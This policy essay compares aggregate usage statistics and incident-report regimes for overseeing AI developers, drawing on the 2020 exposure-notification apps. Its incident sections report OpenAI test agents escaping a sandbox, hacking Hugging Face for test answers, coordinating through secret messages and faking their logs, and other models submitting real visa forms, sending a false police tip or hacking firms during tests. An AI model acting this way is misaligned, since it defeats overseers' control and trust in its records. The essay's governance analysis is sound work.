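Aggregates can also help check safety filters, which matters because counts of refused requests can rise when misuse increases or when the filter improves. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that Anthropic's safety filters had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements helped reveal errors in the filters, which had flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. In a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes, the filters flagged only 31 percent of conversations.

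A regulator could ask for this comparison every quarter. It is more informative than a count of refusals, because it shows what the filters miss as well as what they catch. Its weakness is that the ratings came from Anthropic's own model, and the analysis assumed they were correct.

### How Google's "provably private insights" works

Google's system replaces some of these heuristics with a mathematical limit. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how Google uses the system for Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes and summarizes speech. Suppose Alice has agreed to help improve the app and records a business meeting.

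Her phone first gets an encryption key from a key service, which runs inside a trusted execution environment. The phone checks that the service's software appears in a public log, where outsiders can compare it with the published source code. It then encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy that lists the programs that may process the data and the privacy settings they must use. Google's servers can store and forward the encrypted transcript but can't read it.

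The key service gives the decryption key only to programs named in the policy, and only if they can prove they are running in sealed hardware. Inside that hardware, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose weights anyone can download, assigns the transcript to a topic such as "business meeting". The software resets the model between transcripts so that nothing carries over. Another program counts the transcripts in each topic and adds noise to the counts, and Google receives only the noisy counts.

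Two further rules make the noise effective. The software caps how much one upload can add to the totals, because no finite amount of noise could hide an unlimited contribution. The key service keeps a record of which uploads the programs have already used. Without that record, Google could repeat the same count many times and average the noise away.

A mathematical guarantee limits what the counts reveal, whatever question the model answers. Lagzdin and Ramage point out that even if a developer wrote a question meant to single out one user, the totals would not reveal the answer. Anthropic Insights has no such guarantee, because it relies partly on Claude following instructions to omit private details.

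Google used an epsilon of 1 for its published Recorder results, compared with 8 for a single report in ENPA. The counts can also be more accurate than ENPA's, because Google's software adds noise once, after counting, rather than on every phone. If each upload adds at most one to a single count, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 is enough for an epsilon of 1, however many phones take part.

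The strength of the guarantee depends on what the epsilon applies to. Lagzdin and Ramage describe it as covering each user, but the technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explains that the current system treats each upload separately. The two descriptions agree if every phone uploads once per reporting period. If Alice's phone sends five separate uploads, the guarantee for all five together could be as weak as an epsilon of 5. A regulator would have to specify that the epsilon covers each person's uploads over a stated period.

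"Provably private" describes the totals better than it describes the hardware that keeps the transcripts secret before counting. Outsiders can check which programs Google is running, but they have to trust the sealed hardware and assume that its manufacturer isn't colluding with Google. According to the technical paper, the system also does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the time a computation takes or the length of an encrypted file.

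*Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2026), presented that June, still used Recorder as its example of real-world use. Recorder is a much easier case than a chatbot because the recordings start out on the user's phone. If a chatbot's developer already holds the conversations, the sealed hardware could still show a regulator which program produced the totals.

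Google's counts are also less descriptive than Anthropic's clusters, though researchers are narrowing the gap. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a way to produce written summaries with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The method uses differential privacy to group conversations and extract keywords, and a language model then writes summaries from those keywords. The summaries are protected too, because anything computed only from differentially private results keeps the same guarantee. Anthropic may therefore not always have to rely on heuristics, although noise will probably always blur the smallest groups.

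### What three outside teams learned

In both systems the company normally chooses the questions. A regulator would want to ask its own, and in 2026 Anthropic tested whether outsiders could do so. It invited a Stanford lab that studies language technology, an Oxford lab that studies human information processing, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic believes their studies were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data by outside researchers.

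Each team wrote its own facets. Anthropic then ran them on about 250,000 consumer-plan conversations per team from April and May 2026. Staff reviewed every cluster before sharing it. The teams received descriptions and counts but never saw a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), outside privacy specialists tried and failed to identify users from the results.

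The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Consequential work was most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, users set the direction and Claude assisted.

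A consumer protection agency could use this result as grounds to test the quality of Claude's legal and financial answers before, say, its travel tips, and could ask other developers for the same figure. The result does not show whether the advice was right or whether anybody lost money by following it. It also depends on Claude's judgment of what counts as consequential.

The Oxford team's early results would be less useful to a regulator. Claude tended to be warmer when users were more positive, and to refuse or disagree more when users pushed back. Patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment closely resembled those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing. An official worried about emotional dependence on chatbots might want to follow these measures over time, but they can't show whether Claude's warmth cheers people up or cheerful people draw out a warmer Claude. Anthropic also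 cautions that its published accuracy tests covered conversation topics, not how well Claude judges users' emotions.

METR studied how much time Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, saves its users. It had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared that estimate with the time the task actually took. Preliminary results suggest that newer models save users significantly more time than older ones. To check Claude's estimates, METR compared them with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated.

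Correlation alone doesn't show that Claude's time estimates are accurate. If Claude always guessed twice the true time, its guesses would correlate perfectly with the true times, but every estimated speedup would be double the real one. The ratio between two models' estimated speedups would still be correct, so METR's method is better suited to tracking change than to measuring the size of the benefit. Even the ratio could mislead if people bring different kinds of work to newer models.

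METR's method could eventually be the most valuable of the three for a regulator of frontier developers. METR plans to examine how much AI speeds up research. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that the US government require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A developer could apply METR's measure to its own engineers and report the result. The pilot can't provide that figure because its sample came from consumer subscribers.

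### Asking a question without seeing the data

The teams had trouble wording the questions. Anthropic's own researchers normally revise a question over several weeks, checking each new set of results. The outside teams would have needed a privacy review each time, so they practiced on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected a problem with the wording. A regulator's first questionnaire would probably have similar problems.

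Anthropic also advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. If a facet is defined as what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will report a problem even when there was none. The written descriptions also tend to exaggerate, for example by calling agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". And because the grouping is partly random, two runs on the same data produce different clusters.

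This is a serious limitation, since Nicholas wanted policymakers to know the prevalence of harms. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories for counting, including an option such as "nothing notable", and reserving open-ended clusters for finding out what each category contains. A regulator could combine the two by asking for an open-ended run once a year to look for unanticipated problems, then turning the findings into fixed categories and collecting counts every quarter. ENPA could only collect counts in fixed categories, because its bins were predefined.

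A regulator might also want material the researchers did not get. Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of each team's open-ended clusters because they described how users had evaded its safeguards. These clusters accounted for 3 to 4 percent of conversations. Withholding such details from a public dataset is reasonable, but an authority that oversees misuse would ask for them among the first things, and it could receive them in confidence.

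### What companies publish, and for whom

Other companies now publish aggregates regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from individual ChatGPT accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. It reports what people discuss, how much use is for work, which countries send the most messages per person, and how topics vary with users' stated age. OpenAI released the September figures on October 26, which is quick by the standards of official statistics. Anyone can download the data, which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) compiled as *OpenAI Signals v3.0*.

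OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the process for an earlier version. Software removes personal details from messages and separates the messages from the accounts, and a language model assigns them to predefined categories. OpenAI then adds differentially private noise to the published statistics. OpenAI cites similar work from other companies, including a 2025 study in which Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft classified conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot.

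In July 2026 Google released a much larger analysis, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which classified 14.65 million interactions with Gemini and Google's AI search from two weeks in April. It found that questions about government services and civic obligations were almost twenty times as common as the time people spend on those activities would predict. Nearly half of all medical, legal, financial and government consultations took place outside normal office hours. A public agency could use both findings to decide which services to make easier to use, without knowing who asked.

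| System | What limits the results | Kind of promise about the results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights | Minimum cluster sizes and checks by Claude; staff review in the pilot | Heuristic |
| Google's analysis of Recorder | Differentially private noise, added inside sealed hardware | Mathematical |
| OpenAI Signals | Removal of personal details, then differentially private noise | Mathematical for the noise, heuristic for the removal |
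| Google ATLAS | Removal of personal details and a minimum of 10 users per cluster | Heuristic |

The figures are hard to compare across companies. Iscenko and colleagues report that attempts to automate a whole task made up less than 10 percent of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design. In data from November 2025, Anthropic classified 45 percent of Claude.ai conversations and 75 percent of records from customers using its programming interface as automation, according to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*. Claude's users may automate more, but the companies defined automation differently and studied different kinds of use, so a labor ministry could not tell how much of the gap is real.

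A regulator could solve this by setting the definitions itself, which may be the best reason not to leave aggregate reporting to voluntary publication. There appears to be no public case of a regulator that requires, or regularly receives, summaries of what people do with a frontier developer's systems. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) does give narrower counts, listing 1,633,986 requests for access to personal data in 2024 and 751,976 for deletion. Stein and colleagues note that Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 allows the Office for National Statistics to compel businesses to submit specific data. With a similar power, an AI regulator could require every frontier developer to count automation in the same way.

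## The view that regulators need reports of particular events

In the summer of 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Comparable figures on automation would still not explain how this happened. People who want event reports argue that authorities prevent future failures by finding out how past ones happened, and that totals don't contain this information.

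If a regulator had received only a quarterly table with a 1 in the row for escapes from test environments, it could not have told whether OpenAI had built the environment badly, trained the agents in a way that rewarded cheating, or ignored earlier warnings. Better containment would do little about training that rewards cheating, so without knowing the cause, the regulator would not have known what to require.

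The pandemic precedent supports this view. Exposure notification never had to replace individual reports, because health authorities already received Bob's positive test through ordinary medical reporting and could telephone him. ENPA's totals supplemented those reports. An AI regulator that collected only totals would lack the case reports that health authorities already had.

The argument that regulators need reports of particular events predates the breach. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) held that incidents show how and where safety measures fail, and that developers and governments need a detailed understanding of the risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wanted reports so that the government could coordinate its response to major incidents, investigate their root causes and spot early signs of larger harms. CSET, a research center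 at Georgetown University, proposed combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public, preferably to an independent body. But as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### The Hugging Face breach

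*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Researchers had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk requests and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

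Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It said they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report that three models were involved.

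Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know at that point: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how OpenAI noticed the breach, how long it took to stop it, and whether anything similar had happened before. Some of these questions come from the researcher Stephen Casper. The answers would help show whether the breach was a warning about advanced AI in general or mostly about one badly secured test.

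In late August, OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face intrusion on a systemic failure of alignment and security (Otto, 2026, *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*). It had also let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that the agents had left secret messages for one another on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

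These details suggest specific precautions that a count of incidents would not have, such as preventing agents in separate tests from communicating and storing logs where agents can't edit them. But the investigation covered only 18 days, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. OpenAI decided how much access to give them because no law required an investigation.

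### Why California did not require a report

California has had a reporting law since 2025. *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires them to report "critical safety incidents". An incident qualifies in any of four cases:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
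- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through a single incident involving certain dangerous acts by a model.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

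The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so Arnold and Llerena conclude that only the deception rule could apply. They find it uncertain whether the breach met each part of that rule. In July it was not public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The test measured hacking ability in a confined environment, so it probably did not count as a test designed to elicit an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to satisfy, because the breach was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

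State officials reached a firmer conclusion. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told the news site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office may have reasoned differently from Arnold and Llerena.

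The hearing took place about two weeks before the public learned that agents had faked their logs. That finding makes the deception part of the rule easier to satisfy, though not the part about catastrophic risk. It also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, which is that a developer may have to investigate an incident before anyone can tell whether it was reportable. If the developer doesn't investigate closely, it may never discover the deception, and the duty to report may never arise.

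A broader rule would have problems too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the law still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Arnold and Llerena reply that a vague definition does little harm when a report takes little work. California asks only for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of anything likely to change the government's view of the risks, such as unexpected behavior or a security failure, and save narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. That seems right for the first notice, but a follow-up investigation takes far more work and would still need a clear trigger.

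California may move in this direction. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The recommendations have not become law. OpenAI opposed a stricter state bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, but since the breach its leaders have called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

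### How the European Union handled the same breach

OpenAI also reported the breach to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents". Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. They add that it arguably leaves out an attack like this one. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

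The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. An official who receives an incomplete account of an event can at least see what is missing and ask for it, which is much harder when the report gives only a total.

### What the rules require

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that Illinois has adopted the same deadline and essentially the same definition, also effective at the start of 2027.

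In the EU, a code of practice details the Act's reporting duty. Signing is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission accepts the code as adequate for demonstrating compliance. Signatories must track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm Freshfields notes that the AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices.

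The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to report incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that discovers alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public.

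*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the first steps of a federal process that began in October 2026. The White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a channel for the reports. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing.

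| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Any of the four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests; the state may share reports with other agencies |
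| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same four kinds | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | Exempt from public records requests, even after the office shares a report |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" under the Act; the code sets deadlines by severity | EU AI Office | The Act's confidentiality rules; sharing with other countries requires a confidentiality agreement |
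| US federal process, from October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models; the voluntary practices also cover near misses | "Immediately" | Federal officials, through a channel that Michael is designing; NIST, the NSA and CISA under the voluntary practices | Apparently no public rule yet |

The federal practices have the broadest reporting trigger but are not legally binding. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition does not require injury, deception, catastrophic risk or any effect on people outside the company, so the Hugging Face breach would seem to meet it as soon as the agents left the sandbox.

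If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the practices do not define the result as a control incident, because the attacker is the main cause. The White House task force has a broader scope, which includes hacks of AI systems and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

### When the state does the aggregating

California combines event reports with aggregates but, unlike in ENPA, the regulator sees individual reports before they are aggregated. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes a confidential portal through which developers and members of the public report incidents. Cal OES must review the developers' reports and may review the public's. Starting January 1, 2027, it must produce an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about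 the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.

The law requires the office to send this report to the governor and the legislature but does not expressly require it to publish the report. The public will probably see it anyway, because the office must submit it under Section 9795 of the Government Code, a general provision for agency reports, and the California State Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports Received* (2026) directs readers to a public website for reports sent under that section. The office must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. New York will start a similar annual report in 2028.

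Unlike the health authorities that used ENPA, California's officials will have the individual reports and can regroup them to answer new questions, while the public will see only the summary. This keeps most of the information an investigator needs, but it relies on the state to keep the individual reports secret.

The first report could be nearly empty. If the Hugging Face breach did not qualify, few other incidents so far are likely to have qualified, and Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no AI breakout had clearly met the state threshold. An annual total of zero would be accurate under the law's definition but would give a misleading picture of the incidents that occurred that year.

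### GovAI's seven recommendations

On September 18, 2026, GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on how to change these rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had hacked and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, so Kara concludes that the laws have important gaps. The brief makes seven recommendations:

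1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to the agent responsible.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.
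7. Require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, check that they do it, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The case for reporting near misses is that they are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weakness with less harm. The October practices define a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. The definition could cover a handful of events a year or thousands, depending on how officials read "reasonably foreseeable". A regulator that received thousands would have to sort them into categories and count them, which would produce something like an aggregate.

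Independent investigations would address the biggest weakness of the inquiry into Hugging Face, which was that the company under investigation set the inquiry's limits. US Senator Ed Markey has proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The EU's rules do not require outside investigations or require developers to share what they learn with competitors.

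The recommendations on tracing and preserving data would help investigators. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but the public did not learn whose agent it was for another five days. The agents faked parts of their own logs, so an investigator would have needed a separate record that the agents couldn't alter. The federal practices also call for tamper-resistant logs and for companies to reconstruct what their agents did.

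The safe harbor is the most debatable item. Hoefer explains that a candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to prove. Companies' lawyers will therefore push for short, vague reports, and the safe harbor is meant to address this. But a safe harbor that protects too much could leave people harmed by an AI system unable to hold its developer responsible. A pilot seems sensible because nobody yet knows how much protection it would take to get honest reports.

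### Events with no customer in them

Many of the incidents of 2026 happened before release or inside a company. Hoefer describes one that Anthropic disclosed. The company was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form, but the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Merken and Scarcella report that Claude models hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, and Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini did the same during an outside lab's test.

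The privacy argument for aggregates is much weaker in these cases. Supporters of aggregate reporting want to protect users' conversations, but no customer was talking to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had set the task and had the logs on its own systems, so it could have given a regulator the full record of the run without exposing anyone's conversation.

Exposure notification dealt only with users' own data, but AI developers hold both their users' conversations and records of their own tests. A regulator could accept totals for the conversations and still demand detailed accounts of what happened in the tests.

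Test records still need some protection. They can reveal trade secrets or software flaws that attackers could use, and they sometimes involve outsiders. One of Anthropic's models, for example, sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. But regulators can handle these risks by limiting who reads a report and when they publish it. SB 53 already requires the state to limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

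Internal events may also matter more over time. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first to use their own best models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public gets. If AI speeds up a company's research, the gap between its internal and public systems could widen. Statistics about customers would then cover older models with more safeguards and leave out the most capable ones.

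SB 53 does require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Arnold and Llerena warn that duties like this can give a company a reason to make fewer or less thorough assessments, if it has to report only the ones it makes and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

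Some events do involve customers, and investigating them may require records that identify people. Anthropic needed such records to confirm that somebody was coordinating the requests for search-engine keywords. A regulator investigating a fraud or a cyberattack would face the same problem. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities often can't know which details they need until after a serious event, and so need powers to investigate.

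A law could limit those powers by letting the regulator demand identifiable logs only for a particular incident, covering the accounts and dates involved. This would intrude on some people's privacy, but far less than permanent access to everyone's chats would. It would work only if the developer still had the logs, which is a practical reason for GovAI's rule on preserving data.

### What event reports leave out

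Supporters of aggregate reporting reply that some harms don't occur as distinct events. Suppose a chatbot often gives people the wrong deadline for appealing a decision on their benefits. Each person loses a little money, and few trace the loss to the chatbot. No single conversation would count as a critical safety incident, yet the total harm could exceed that of an attack that makes the news. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could also grow for months without any one event to report.

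California's definition of catastrophic risk requires the deaths or damage to arise from a single incident, so it excludes harm that accumulates over many. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* similarly criticizes the EU's guidelines for high-risk systems for assuming that one system causes one failure, when harm can build up through many interactions between systems. Better wording could bring some of these cases under the law, but someone would still have to notice them, and slow harms are often visible only in statistics.

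Event reports also lack a denominator, such as the number of agent runs. If developer A reports 5 escapes from test environments in a year with one million agent runs, and developer B reports 20 in a year with ten million, A's rate is 5 per million runs and B's is 2. A regulator with only the reports would probably investigate B first, even though A has the higher rate.

Even the rates could mislead, because B may monitor its agents more closely and catch more of what they do. Hoefer expects a growing collection of reports to show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. That is plausible for failures that companies notice and report. But the collection can't show how common a failure is among all runs, and a rise in reports from one year to the next could come from worse behavior, better detection or more use.

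Advocates of event reports accept some aggregate reporting. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report less urgent events periodically, and that laws could let them anonymize and aggregate those reports to avoid punishing companies that look for problems. To supply the missing denominator, a regulator could add to its incident form the number of agent runs the developer carried out in the same period, with tests and internal use counted separately. This figure would disclose nothing about any user, but developers might object that it reveals how much computing power they devote to research.

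## The view that the design leaves companies in charge

AI developers choose most of what outsiders learn about their systems, so a developer that objects to publishing a figure can usually withhold it. Critics of exposure notification saw a similar problem in 2020. Apple and Google decided what health authorities could learn from people's phones, and most elected governments that wanted something different accepted their decision. If AI regulators copied this arrangement, they might protect users' conversations but let companies decide what regulators know.

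### The fight over background Bluetooth

In March 2020 Singapore released TraceTogether, the first Bluetooth contact tracing app, which matched contacts centrally. PEPP-PT, a European consortium, proposed a similar system. According to Hoepman, the proposal raised serious privacy concerns, and a large group of academics led by Carmela Troncoso of EPFL, a Swiss university, broke away and rushed to publish a decentralized alternative in which phones did the matching. Apple and Google announced their own decentralized design at about the same time.

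A restriction on iPhones made the centralized design almost unworkable, so governments could not freely choose the design they preferred. Apple did not let apps send Bluetooth signals while the phone was locked or the app was in the background. Anyone using a government's own app had to keep the phone unlocked and the app open. Apple lifted the restriction only for apps built on the system it had designed with Google.

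Apple and Google barred apps that used the system from collecting location data. South China Morning Post's *Apple, Google ban use of location tracking in contact tracing apps* (2020) reports that the companies said a primary goal was to keep governments from compiling data on citizens. They allowed one app per country, with exceptions for countries that took a state or regional approach (Gadgets 360, 2020). Apple (2020) told US attorneys general that developers also had to accept an extra agreement containing privacy obligations. According to a Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral, governments could not add the system to an existing app that used location or a central server, so North Dakota had to build a second app.

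Britain began developing a centralized app without the companies in early March. According to The Conversation, it detected about 75 percent of Android phones but, in some circumstances, only about 4 percent of iPhones. In June the government switched to Apple and Google's system. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, called Apple "intransigent". Chatham House, a British think tank, puts the cost of the abandoned app at about £11.8 million. The replacement came out on September 24, and people had downloaded it 19 million times by the end of October.

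Germany, Italy and Denmark switched too. France's digital minister, Cédric O, complained on television that Apple was refusing to help in a crisis, and added, "We will remember that." In June, France went ahead with a central app, without background access.

### What health officials could not see

Officials complained that the warnings went only to phone users. Vern Dosch, who helped run contact tracing in North Dakota, said the system did nothing to help with the health department's own work. With central records, officials could have seen where infections were clustering, given contact tracers a list of people to call, and decided where to increase testing. All the public health professionals Chatham House interviewed said epidemiology needs centralized data. One epidemiologist argued that a central system is also easier to audit and to adapt as evidence accumulates.

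Britain's first app could also act sooner, because it could take account of symptoms that users reported. In the earlier example, Bob caught the virus on day 0 but had no verification code until day 7. The British app might have warned Alice once Bob developed a fever. The Conversation points out that people may be contagious about two days before they have symptoms, so waiting for a test result could be too late. But warnings based on symptoms would have sent some people home because somebody near them had a cold.

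Several experts dismissed the system. Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, called it largely a distraction. Bambauer and Ray wrote that the University of Arizona's app was "destined to be useless" because its designers had mainly sought near-zero privacy risk. The later estimates from Washington State and from England and Wales, though uncertain, make "useless" hard to defend.

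Part of the complaint could also be fixed. ENPA later supplied totals, and the British app's daily packets, which needed Apple and Google's approval, supplied much more. In *CoVista*, Culler, Dutta and colleagues (2020) suggested putting phones or cheap beacons in shops and buses and treating each place as if it were a person. If an infected passenger had ridden a bus, the beacon on board would detect the match, and the bus company could choose to tell the health authority.

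### Three objections to who decided

Hoepman's argument about control has four steps:

1. A contact tracing app needs Bluetooth in the background.
2. On iPhones only Apple can grant this, and it did so only for apps built on the companies' system.
3. That system does the matching inside the operating system and gives the app a limited summary of each match.
4. Apple and Google therefore dictate how contact tracing works, without any outside oversight.

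The first three steps are largely documented. The fourth seems a little too strong because, as Culler and colleagues note, health authorities still defined what counted as an exposure. It would be more accurate to say that the companies set the outer limits and could change them when they wished.

Hoepman also argues that a health authority could have built a central system on top of the framework, because the operating system asks for the user's permission before it releases exposure keys but not before it checks for matches. An approved app could send every match, along with the user's identity, to a government server without the user noticing. The server would then have a list of people who had been near somebody infected, though not a map of everybody's contacts. The only safeguard was the companies' vetting of apps, which Hoepman points out they could have done without building the system.

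One of these arguments is that the companies restricted governments, and the other is that the restrictions were weak. The two are compatible because in both cases a company set the limit on a health authority and could change it, and outsiders had little means of checking that decision.

Buzzell (2020), in *Public Goods From Private Data*, objects to the political theory behind the design. Health authorities have long had the power to compel people to provide information for contact tracing, and privacy has rarely been much of an obstacle. Apple and Google's rules instead treat data as private property and the government as the citizen's adversary, and they make emergency powers depend on individual consent and the two companies' cooperation. Buzzell describes this as privatizing a question of public health policy.

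Buzzell also sees a paradox. A government can justify an intrusive measure only if it works. Strong privacy rules made contact tracing less effective and so harder to justify, but weaker rules would also have made it less effective, by putting people off using it. The later estimates weaken the claim about strong rules, since the private version seems to have prevented many infections. Buzzell's proposed solution, which is still relevant to AI, is to treat aggregate data as a public resource that the state holds in trust for its citizens, like the broadcast spectrum. If that is right, storing millions of conversations does not entitle a company to decide which totals the public may have.

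Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell, called Apple and Google's appeal to privacy a "flamboyant smokescreen" in motoring.co.za's *Apple, Google build coronavirus-tracking system* (2020), a reprint of a Washington Post story. She said the companies had tolerated mass data collection for years and were now blocking a use that was critical to public health. She would rather trust doctors and health authorities with health data because the law constrains them.

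The charge of hypocrisy proves little, because a company with a poor record on privacy can still be right that a government database is dangerous. Nissenbaum's point about legal constraints is harder to answer. When Britain launched its first app without the legally required data protection assessment, critics could hold the government to account. Chatham House says that both sides' preferred outcomes had merit, but it calls the companies that overruled Britain unelected and unaccountable.

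### The case for limits that governments cannot lift

Defenders of the design reply that governments can go back on their promises, so it is safer if the records never reach a server where someone could demand them. Apple and Google also operate in nearly every country, and letting Britain build a central database would have made it harder for them to refuse a government that wanted to track its opponents. The companies themselves warned about setting this precedent. Apple had made a similar argument when it refused to build a back door into iPhones for the US government.

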